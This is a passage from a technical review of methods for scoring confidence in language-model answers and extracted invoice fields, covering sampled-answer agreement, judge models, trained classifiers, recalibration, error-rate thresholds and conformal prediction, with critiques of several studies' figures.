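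The methods tested also included chain-of-thought prompting, asking for a confidence in each reasoning step, asking for several candidate answers, and having the model judge its earlier answer in a separate conversation. No method was best in all cases. With chain-of-thought, GPT-4 solved 93.6% of a set of school arithmetic problems and gave a confidence of 100% every time. Its ECE was only 0.064, but because its confidence never varied, it could not be used to tell wrong answers from right ones.

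Sampling several answers helped more. For GPT-3.5 with chain-of-thought, the average AUROC over five datasets was 0.564 for the confidence stated with a single answer and 0.730 for the score for agreement among five answers.

Xiong and colleagues then combined the two by weighting each vote by its stated confidence $C_i$:

$$C = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)\,C_i}{\sum_i C_i}$$

Suppose three answers give April with confidences of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90, and two give March with 0.70 and 0.60. April's agreement score is 0.60, but its weighted score is 2.80 / 4.10, or 0.68. If the model always writes 0.95, the weighted score equals the agreement score.

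With five answers from GPT-4, this weighting improved the AUROC on five of six datasets but lowered it on arithmetic from 0.844 to 0.410, so the average stayed at 0.669. Another method estimated probabilities from how the model ranked its candidates in each answer. It improved calibration, lowering the average ECE from 0.120 to 0.069, but barely changed the AUROC.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

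The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Tian and colleagues asked short factual questions, while many of Xiong and colleagues' tasks require reasoning. When GPT-3.5 answered the arithmetic problems without chain-of-thought, it was usually wrong but still confident, and its ECE was 0.660. With chain-of-thought, the ECE fell to 0.101, mostly because more answers were right. The AUROC also fell, from 0.650 to 0.548, so the stated confidence was better calibrated but less useful for finding errors.

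The choice of metric explains another part of the difference between the two papers' results. Tian and colleagues' main result concerns ECE, but they also measured accuracy when the model may skip its least confident answers. On that measure, stated confidence and the share of ten answers that agree were often close. For GPT-4 on trivia, stated confidence scored slightly lower, at 0.937 compared with 0.950. This fits better than the ECE result with Xiong and colleagues' finding that repeated answers are the better guide to errors.

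How stated confidence compares with actual token probabilities also depends on the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept the answers of five small open models fixed and measured their token probabilities after different prompts. The token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answers, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the prompt clearly reversed which score was better. For extraction, the relevant token probabilities are those from the request that produced the record.

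### Overconfidence in newer models

Some recent models do much better on ordinary questions. Dai and Wang report an average ECE of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-5.2 on questions about general knowledge, school arithmetic and common misconceptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an ECE of 0.15 and an AUROC of 0.79. It gave a confidence of 100 for 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those were right.

The tasks differ from those of 2023, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. GPT-5.2's average accuracy of 81% is also surprisingly low, given that GPT-4 solved 93.6% of the same kind of arithmetic problem. If the scoring marked some correct answers as wrong, the newer models were less overconfident than these figures suggest.

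Reasoning before answering seems to make a model's stated confidence more reliable. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six open reasoning models with similar models that lack extended reasoning, and found that the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On trivia, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was hardly more accurate than GLM-4 (82.4% against 81.4%), but its ECE was 0.029 instead of 0.084 and its AUROC 0.777 instead of 0.675. The tables contain identical figures for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, which looks like a copying error, so the count of 33 may be wrong.

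More reasoning does not always improve calibration. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash's overconfidence on a set of climate statements rose from 6 to 21 points when its reasoning budget rose from 0 to 384 tokens. That test compared the model's estimates with experts' confidence in each statement, which is a different task from judging its own answer. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), more reasoning made models more confident on questions they got wrong at every level of reasoning, and the ECE on these questions rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. But *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that longer reasoning lowered confidence and improved calibration on tasks with several solutions. A team can only learn whether more reasoning helps by comparing effort levels on its own documents.

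Very hard questions still produce severe overconfidence. Scale AI uses models' stated confidence to calculate a calibration error on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. It resembles ECE but gives more weight to large gaps. Wikiwand's *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces the figures from 1 May 2026. The last column adds accuracy and calibration error, which gives an upper limit on the model's average confidence:

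| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 4% | 80% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 47% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44% | 38% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 51% | 97% |

GPT-5.4 Pro's calibration error is less than half of Nova Pro's, but the two models' limits are almost the same. Higher accuracy alone could therefore explain GPT-5.4 Pro's lower calibration error, even if it is no more cautious than Nova Pro.

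There is little direct evidence on extraction. In 2023, ChatGPT's stated confidence was nearly the same for right and wrong values. More recently, *Beyond Logprobs* tested stated confidence on invoices and found an AUROC of 0.692, about the same as for token probabilities. The better results for GPT-5.2 come from questions without a document, so they may not apply to reading a smudged invoice number or an ambiguous date.

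### Asking the same model or a different judge

A model acts as a judge when it is asked, in a second request, whether an extracted value is correct. The judge can be the model that extracted the value or a different one.

Asking the same model for its confidence in a separate step has had mixed results. Tian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 in a second turn of the same conversation, and its expected calibration error (ECE) on trivia was 0.131, worse than the 0.068 it had when it gave the answer and confidence together. Xiong and colleagues asked in a separate conversation, which for GPT-4 was the most consistent improvement over a simple prompt.

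In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) offer a possible explanation for overconfidence. They showed six open models the same answers to multiple-choice questions, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. Average confidence was 18 percentage points higher for answers presented as the model's own. The difference ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 for Qwen3 30B.

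Presenting answers as the user's also improved calibration, but the models rated all four options for each question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong and almost anything that lowered confidence would have helped. On invoices, where most values are right, presenting answers this way could make a model underconfident. It is still easy to try, because the program only has to send the invoice and the proposed date in a new request without the earlier conversation, as in the last row of the table of prompts.

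Asking for a confidence rating in a new request doesn't guarantee a good judgement. Kim and Kang also had their models rate answers without knowing who had written them. On average, the models gave the correct answer only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong one. They rated both answers the same in 46% of pairs and the wrong answer higher in 22%. When a model had first answered a question wrongly, it rated its own wrong answer about as highly as the correct one.

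Those models had to rely on memory, whereas a judge of an invoice can check the page. Checking should help more with invented values such as PO-2071 than with the subtotal, which does appear there. The prompt should therefore request the label next to the amount first, and then the confidence.

A different model used as a judge can catch an error the first model makes every time, although strong models share many errors and a weaker judge may reject correct values. The judge's input also includes the proposed value, which could influence its score. A second model that extracts the date without the first answer in its input avoids this influence and provides an alternative value when the two answers differ. However, a judge has the advantage of returning a graded score even when it accepts the value.

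Researchers can also train a judge instead of asking it for a number. *VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) gave a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, the document and the values that Gemini 3 Flash had extracted, and had it mark where each value appears on the page. A small classifier then used the open model's internal states to estimate whether each value was right. On document types from its training data, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.914, compared with 0.730 for one that used only the open model's token probabilities.

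That result required 75,469 fields with known answers, and the AUROC fell to 0.54 and 0.80 on two unfamiliar types of form. The system also scores whether it has marked the right place on the page. Labelling about 120 fields from each new type raised the AUROC of that score from 0.641 to 0.905 on one type and from 0.675 to 0.829 on the other.

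## Combining signals and choosing what to review

Usually, a program accepts every field whose confidence score meets or exceeds a set threshold and sends the rest to a person, who checks them against the document. Coverage is the share of fields the program accepts, and selective risk is the share of accepted fields whose values are wrong.

### Two thresholds for 1,000 fields

Suppose a model extracts 1,000 fields and gets 60 of them wrong. These invented figures compare two thresholds:

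| | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| Fields accepted | 800 | 500 |
| Coverage | 80% | 50% |
| Wrong values accepted | 16 | 3 |
| Error rate among accepted fields | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| Fields sent to a person | 200 | 500 |
| Wrong values among those | 44 | 57 |

With the lower threshold, a reviewer finds an error in roughly every fifth field. The higher threshold adds 300 fields to the review but only 13 errors, or one in 23. If each check costs 0.50, the extra checks cost 150.00, so they are worthwhile only if an undetected error costs more than about 11.50 on average.

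The share of fields accepted without review overstates the share of invoices that skip review, because one doubtful field sends the whole invoice to a reviewer. If the program accepted each field independently with probability 0.8, 33% of five-field invoices would skip review, but only 1% of twenty-field invoices would. Low scores tend to cluster on bad documents, so the real shares should be higher.

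Plotting the error rate among accepted fields against coverage, for every possible threshold, gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under it (AURC) condenses the curve into one number. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the formula for $N$ answers, sorted from the highest score to the lowest:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i, \qquad R_i = \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j=1}^{i} e_j$$

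Here $e_j$ is 1 if answer $j$ is wrong and 0 if it is right, so $R_i$ is the error rate among the $i$ most confident answers. If five answers, ordered from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, the error rates are 0, 0, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.40, and the area is 0.20. A perfect score would put both errors last and give an area of 0.13. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) notes that a random score gives a flat curve at the overall error rate, which is 0.40 here.

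A smaller area is better, but the area also depends on how often the extraction model is wrong, so it can only be used to compare scores on the same set of records. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) notes that the area is an average over evenly spaced levels of coverage. It therefore gives 10% coverage as much weight as 90%, and a buyer who wants to accept most fields should look at the high-coverage end of the curve instead.

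### Checks against the document

Agreement among repeated answers and stated confidence both come from the model itself, which can be consistently and confidently wrong. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, tested both signals on invoices and advertising order forms with Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The AUROC was 0.54 to 0.73 for agreement among five answers and 0.55 to 0.74 for stated confidence. They attribute the result for agreement to errors that the model repeats in every answer. Their remedy, developed at the Singapore bank OCBC, adds evidence from outside the model.

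A program can check whether each extracted value occurs in the page's text, after converting both to a common format so that 1200.00 matches "1,200.00". If the search finds nothing, the value is probably wrong, as with the invented purchase order number PO-2071.

A match is weaker evidence, because the value can belong to another field, as Northgate's subtotal does. The dates 4 March and 3 April also both match the same printed digits.

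Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, measured how much more accurate extracted values are when a program can find them in the source text. Claude Sonnet 5 extracted 13,859 fields from the text of 800 receipts, and automatic scoring marked 49.0% of the values correct. The program located a source for 60.7% of the values, and accuracy was 35 points higher for these than for the rest, or about 63% compared with 28%. More than a third of the values found in the text were therefore still scored as wrong.

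Short values often match text on the page by coincidence. Gurram therefore divides the strength of a match by the number of places that match equally well, so a quantity of "2" that appears four times gets a quarter of the original strength.

Jin and colleagues check whether a value is in its usual place by measuring its position relative to the nearest word that looks like a label, then comparing that with the field's position in similar past documents. The method does not use the label's wording, so Northgate's subtotal, next to the word "subtotal", could look as well placed as the total next to "total due". Checking the wording would distinguish the two.

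Consistency checks can catch some extraction errors. The subtotal and the VAT should add up to the total, and some identifiers, such as international bank account numbers, contain check digits that expose most typing errors. The schema does not request Northgate's subtotal or VAT, so the buyer has to extract those too to use the first check. That check can still fail on a correct record if the invoice includes a delivery charge, or pass on a wrong one if the model calculated an amount instead of reading it.

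**Was the page readable?** OCR software reports how reliably it recognised each word. A program can also measure how sharp the image is around an extracted value by checking how abruptly the brightness changes there. Both measures help with scans and photographs, but hardly at all with PDFs that already contain text.

Jin and colleagues combined these signals with the stated confidence and a second model's answer in a classifier made of many small decision trees, trained on fields with known answers. The AUROC rose to between 0.91 and 0.997. At a target error rate of 10%, the system accepted 49% to 72% of the fields, compared with only 0.1% to 7.0% using the models' own scores.

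The highest AUROC figures come from synthetic invoices with fixed templates, where position is unusually informative. An error rate of 10% is far too high for payments. The benefit of outside evidence also depends on the model. In Gurram's test, stated confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.845, and the best trained combination reached 0.925.

### ExtractConf's two readings

ExtractConf, the system from *Beyond Logprobs*, gets part of its evidence by having GPT-4o read each document in two ways. In the first, called Hunter, GPT-4o looks for a value for each field in the schema. In the second, called Mapper, it starts from the document and lists the values that stand out on the page.

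The two readings should fail differently. Hunter has a slot to fill, so it tends to invent values for missing fields. Mapper has no slots and tends to overlook inconspicuous values. If Hunter returns PO-2071 for Northgate and Mapper lists no purchase order number, the value is suspect. If Hunter gives the total due as 1000.00 and Mapper gives it as 1200.00, at least one has picked the wrong amount.

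A program turns each field into 40 numbers. They include logprob statistics from both readings, OCR confidence, the similarity between the two values, the distance between the places where the readings found them, the sharpness of the image there and the type of field. A classifier called CatBoost, also built from decision trees, converts these numbers into a score. It learned from 1,072 fields from real invoices, and the test used another 267, of which 26.6% were wrong:

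| Signals | Trained classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Average logprob of the value | No | 0.705 |
| Stated confidence | No | 0.692 |
| Agreement among five answers | No | 0.744 |
| Location on the page | Yes | 0.814 |
| Agreement between the two readings | Yes | 0.828 |
| Logprobs and entropy | Yes | 0.880 |
| Text recognition (OCR) | Yes | 0.896 |
| Everything except the document-led reading | Yes | 0.911 |
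| Everything | Yes | 0.928 |

The main comparison, between the full system's 0.928 and the simple scores in the first three rows, mixes two changes. The full system uses more signals and, unlike the simple scores, was trained on labelled invoices. A classifier trained only on logprob statistics and the field type reaches 0.880, so nearly four-fifths of the improvement over the average logprob needs no outside evidence. Part of that gain may come from learning which types of field GPT-4o usually gets wrong. A fairer test would also have trained a small classifier on stated confidence or agreement.

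The OCR row matters most for users of current closed models, because the full system depends on GPT-4o's logprobs, which most newer flagship models do not return. The OCR features reach 0.896 without logprobs. The paper does not report a version that leaves out only the logprobs, but that version would probably score at least as well as OCR alone.

*Beyond Logprobs* reads too much into the strong OCR result when it concludes that documents, not models, cause most extraction errors. According to the paper's list of features, the two most important measure how much of the recognised text near the extracted value closely resembles that value. They therefore at least partly check the value against the source, and a value the model invented would fail that check even on a perfectly sharp page.

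The test set is small, with about 71 wrong fields, so an AUROC near 0.9 has a standard error of roughly 0.02, or more if errors cluster in the same documents. The gap between 0.705 and 0.928 is much too large to be due to chance, but the gain from 0.911 to 0.928, which the paper credits to the document-led reading, could be due to chance.

Two other results in the paper cannot be right as stated. It reports 99.1% accuracy at 80% coverage, which means accepting 214 of the 267 fields. Only about 196 of the 267 were correct, so accuracy could be at most 92%. The reported AURC of 0.043 is also too low, since an AUROC of 0.928 at this error rate implies an AURC of at least 0.056. The paper used only one extraction model, and its author works at Perfios, a software company.

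Without retraining, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.858 on 828 fields from receipts. This is encouraging, because trained confidence estimators often fail on new material. In *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, Ha and Vo (2025) trained estimators on the internal states of Llama 2 7B. On multiple-choice questions, the AUROC fell from 0.72–0.78 on the training task to 0.52–0.67 on other tasks. But receipts are fairly similar to invoices, and the ExtractConf paper gives no AUROC for the simple scores on receipts, so it is unclear how much of ExtractConf's lead over them remained.

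### BSDetector and CONSTRUCT

ExtractConf needs labelled training data and OCR. Two methods from the company Cleanlab need neither, because they combine only answers from language models. The first, BSDetector, comes from Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*. It scores an existing answer in three steps:

1. Request five more answers at a temperature of 1, with a prompt that asks for reasoning. Compare each with the original answer. The similarity is 80% a small language model's estimate that the two do not contradict each other and 20% an exact match (1 or 0). The average over the five is the consistency $O$.
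2. Ask the model twice whether the original answer is correct. "Correct" counts as 1, "not sure" as 0.5 and "incorrect" as 0. The average is the self-assessment $S$.
3. Combine the two: $C = 0.7\,O + 0.3\,S$.

Suppose the original answer dates the Northgate invoice to 3 April, four of the five new answers agree, and the fifth gives 4 March, with a similarity of 0.04. Then $O$ is 0.81. If the model answers "correct" once and "not sure" once, $S$ is 0.75 and the final score is 0.79.

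The fixed weights limit how much the second step can change the score. If all five answers give the subtotal as the total due, $O$ is 1 and the score cannot fall below 0.70, even if the model twice labels the amount incorrect.

With two OpenAI models, BSDetector's AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.83 on common-sense and trivia questions, and between 0.87 and 0.95 on two sets of arithmetic problems. These are the results for the newer model:

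| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Repeated answers alone | Self-assessment alone | BSDetector |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 0.660 | 0.831 | 0.951 |
| Simple word problems | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.927 |
| Common sense | 0.583 | 0.506 | 0.769 |
| Trivia | 0.689 | 0.655 | 0.817 |

Some of the gain on arithmetic has little to do with combining signals. The five new answers came from a prompt with reasoning, but the original answer did not, and the original was right only 47% of the time on school arithmetic. Comparing a weak answer with five better ones finds errors well, but it works less well when the original request already includes reasoning. Chen and Mueller did not test extraction.

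Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, adapted the idea to records. Their method, CONSTRUCT, drops the repeated answers. It sends the document, the schema and the finished record to a judge model in five parallel requests, each with different instructions:

| Request | Score for the record | Score for each field |
|---|---|---|
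| Argue why the record may be wrong, then rate it | 0–100 | None |
| Rate every field with a number | Calculated from the fields | 0–100 |
| Rate every field in words | Calculated from the fields | Five levels, from "Certain" to "Likely Incorrect" |
| List the incorrect fields, then rate the record | 0–100 | 0.1 if listed, otherwise 0.9 |
| Assess the evidence for every field, list the doubtful ones, then rate the record | 0–10 | 0.1 if listed, otherwise 0.9 |

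The program rescales the four scores for each field to run from 0 to 1, then averages them. If Northgate's total due of 1000.00 gets 0.10, "Uncertain" (0.25), 0.1 and 0.9, its final score is 0.34.

CONSTRUCT scores a record by taking the harmonic mean of its field scores. A single low score pulls this mean down sharply. With four fields at 0.95 and one at 0.10, the harmonic mean is 0.35, while the ordinary mean is 0.78. The harmonic mean therefore suits tasks where one wrong field makes the whole record wrong.

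Goh and Mueller tested CONSTRUCT on financial news, personal data, insurance claims and data tables, using records extracted by GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and three other models. GPT-4.1 mini was the judge throughout. CONSTRUCT had the highest AUROC for whole records on every dataset and for every model, ahead of logprobs and a single judge. For individual fields, it also beat sending a separate judge request for each field, which costs more. Removing any one of the five requests lowered the AUROC by 3% to 6%, and adding more requests raised it by less than 1%.

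A small judge can find errors in a stronger model's records, which is useful for extraction because checking a value against the page is often easier than finding it. But the comparison leaves out agreement among repeated extractions, the most obvious alternative for closed models. The judge that CONSTRUCT beat was also not a strong baseline, since its prompt came from a 2023 method for rating chat answers and included helpfulness and creativity as criteria. CONSTRUCT's prompts require strict checks of each field, so better instructions may explain part of its lead.

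Cleanlab sells this kind of scoring as its Trustworthy Language Model. In the company article *Real-Time Error Detection for LLM Structured Outputs*, Goh and Mueller (2025) report a 25% improvement in precision and recall and suggest that customers could review 1–5% of cases and automate the rest. Their own benchmark does not support such a small share for tasks like these. The best result on any of the four datasets was 77% of records entirely correct, so even if the scoring flagged only the records with errors, a person would have to review at least 23% of them all. GPT-5 got 97.9% of the personal data fields right, but only 46% of the records, which had 56 fields each, were entirely correct.

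### Recalibration on labelled examples

A combined score can rank fields well and still be a poor estimate of the probability that a value is right. Recalibration corrects this with a sample of fields that people have checked. Xie and colleagues describe two common methods. Histogram binning replaces every score in a range with the accuracy measured in that range. Isotonic regression does much the same but never lets a higher score map to a lower probability. With 100 checked fields in each group:

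| Original score | Fields that were right | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0.85 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 0.75 | 84 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| 0.65 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The two middle groups are in the wrong order, probably by chance, so isotonic regression merges them.

A third method, logistic calibration, fits the curve $p = 1/(1+e^{-(a+bs)})$ to the scores $s$, with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. It can be used with closed models when a program calculates the score outside the model, although Xie and colleagues regard it as unsuitable for them on the grounds that it requires internal access or fine-tuning. ExtractConf fits such a curve to its final scores, which lowered its ECE from 0.199 to 0.048, and isotonic regression lowered it to 0.034. On receipts, the curve lowered the ECE from 0.237 to 0.025, but only after it was fitted to labelled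 receipts.

The AUROC stayed at 0.928 with the curve and fell to 0.926 with isotonic regression. One increasing function for all fields cannot improve their order, so it cannot help a reviewer find more errors, but separate functions for each field can. If dates with a score of 0.9 are right 80% of the time and invoice numbers with the same score are right 99% of the time, recalibrating the two separately moves those dates ahead of those invoice numbers in the review queue.

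Calibrated probabilities also let a buyer take the cost of an error into account. If a check costs $c$ and an undetected error costs $L$, the check pays when

$$(1-p)\,L > c$$

If checking a field costs 0.50 and an error costs 10.00, the program should accept fields with at least a 0.95 probability of being correct. If an error costs 200.00, the threshold rises to 0.9975. A threshold that high is hard to justify with data, because it takes about 1,200 checked fields without a single error to show, with 95% confidence, that accuracy exceeds 99.75%.

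### A threshold for a target error rate

A team can skip the probabilities and choose the threshold directly from checked fields. Gurram describes the usual rule for a target error rate $\alpha$:

$$\tau = \min\left\{t : \frac{1 + E(t)}{1 + A(t)} \le \alpha\right\}$$

$A(t)$ is the number of checked fields with a score of at least $t$, and $E(t)$ is the number of errors among them. Adding 1 to both makes the rule slightly cautious. In the example with 1,000 fields and a target of 2%, a threshold of 0.90 narrowly misses the target at 17/801 (2.1%), and 0.97 easily meets it at 4/501 (0.8%).

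Gurram found three ways in which this rule goes wrong on real documents, using a target of 10%:

- **Fields from one document are not independent.** If a receipt is hard to read, many of its fields are wrong together. The checked fields carried only about half as much information as their number suggested, and in one test the error rate exceeded the target in half of all random splits of the data.
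- **The classifier and the threshold came from the same fields.** The classifier looked better on these than on new ones. It accepted 41.6% of fields, but 12.7% of those were wrong. Using separate documents for the two steps gave 26.6% coverage and a 9.2% error rate.
- **Many fields had the same score.** A threshold accepts or rejects tied fields together. When one signal was missing, the most confident group the program could select contained 245 fields with an error rate of 11.4%, so no threshold met the target. Agreement among five answers, which takes only a few values, invites the same problem.

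With the second problem fixed but not the first, the best practical version accepted 31.8% of the 13,859 receipt fields at an average error rate of 9.6%, but it missed the target in 47.5% of splits. The strictest version, which uses the document as the unit and is designed to meet the target with high probability, accepted only 6.0% of fields.

Those figures come from difficult data, and faulty labels made them look worse. Three people checked a sample of the accepted fields and found only 1.3% wrong, whereas the automatic scoring had marked many correct values as wrong. A team that calibrates on faulty labels can end up reviewing far more fields than it needs to.

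### Conformal prediction without token probabilities

Conformal prediction methods turn almost any score into a decision with a statistical guarantee. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) uses them to accept or reject items extracted from drug labels and radiology reports. The scores don't need to be calibrated, because the threshold automatically becomes stricter when a model is overconfident.

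The best-known form returns a set of values instead of one. Su, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *API Is Enough*, adapted it to black-box access by replacing token probabilities with the frequency of repeated answers. In its simplest version, for invoice dates, it works like this:

1. Collect $n$ invoices with known dates and choose $\alpha$, the acceptable chance of missing the correct date.
2. Request several answers for each invoice. The score of the correct date is 1 minus its share of the answers, or infinity if it never appears.
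3. Sort the $n$ scores and let $\hat q$ be the $k$-th smallest, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. In other words, $\hat q$ is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil / n$ quantile of the scores.
4. For a new invoice, request the same number of answers and keep every date whose score is at most $\hat q$.

With 99 invoices and $\alpha = 0.10$, $k$ is 90. Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.7. If seven of ten answers date the Northgate invoice to April and three to March, the scores are 0.3 for April and 0.7 for March. The program keeps both dates and sends the invoice to a person. If nine answers give April and one gives March, the scores are 0.1 and 0.9, and the program keeps only April.

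The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new invoice comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its correct date is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The chance that it is among the lowest 90 is therefore at least 90%, and in that case the set contains the correct date. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, although the sets will be larger.

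Shares of ten answers produce many ties, which make the sets larger than necessary. Su and colleagues calculate that estimating a probability to within one percentage point would take 9,604 answers per question. Instead, they break ties with two additional terms:

$$s = -F + \lambda_1 H - \lambda_2 S$$

$F$ is the answer's share, $H$ is the entropy of all the answers, scaled by the number of samples, and $S$ is the answer's similarity in meaning to the most common one. A separate set of labelled examples determines the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. The similarity term makes little sense for invoice numbers, because a nearly correct number is as wrong as any other incorrect one.

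Su and colleagues tested the method on question answering, treating open models such as Llama 2 13B as if they were closed. On trivia questions with $\alpha = 0.25$, 75.3% of the sets contained the right answer. The sets averaged 1.43 answers, slightly fewer than the 1.55 from the best method that used token probabilities. On another dataset with $\alpha = 0.35$, the sets were larger than that method's, averaging 5.33 answers against 4.54. A method that misses the right answer a quarter of the time would be useless for payments. Newer models on easier documents should allow a much smaller $\alpha$, but Su and colleagues did not test extraction or any commercial model.

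### What the guarantee covers

The 90% guarantee is an average over all invoices, so the error rate among those the program accepts can exceed 10%. Suppose 700 of 1,000 invoices produce a single date and are accepted without review, while 300 produce two dates. The guarantee allows 100 misses, and if all of them are among the 700, the error rate for accepted invoices is 14%. A buyer who wants to limit errors among accepted fields needs a threshold set for that error rate, as in Gurram's study.

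Errors that the model repeats every time are the most likely to fall within the permitted 10% of misses. Suppose it returns the subtotal as the total due in all ten answers on 5% of invoices. The correct total then has an infinite score on those invoices, but the guarantee still holds because 5% is within the permitted 10%. Each of those invoices gets a set containing only the wrong value. If the correct value never appeared for 10 or more of the 99 labelled invoices, $\hat q$ would be infinite, and the program would have to keep every possible amount.

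The model could also misread every invoice from one supplier while the overall error rate stays below 10%. Calibrating separately for each large supplier would fix this, but it would require labelled invoices from each one.

Above all, the argument about ranks assumes that new invoices resemble the labelled ones and that the same model processes them in the same way. Suppose a buyer calibrates on British invoices and then starts buying from American suppliers. If the model still reads 03/04/2026 as 3 April in all ten answers, each set contains only that date, and the guarantee no longer limits how often that date is wrong. A new model version, an edited prompt or a different scanner can also invalidate the guarantee, because each can change the scores. Recalibration and Gurram's thresholds depend on the same assumption.

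A buyer therefore needs fresh labels after any known change and a way to detect other changes. Corrections from the review queue cover only low-scoring fields, so people also have to check a random sample of the accepted ones. If about 300 sampled fields contain no errors, the buyer can be 95% confident that the error rate among accepted fields is below 1%, provided the sample includes no more than one field from each document.
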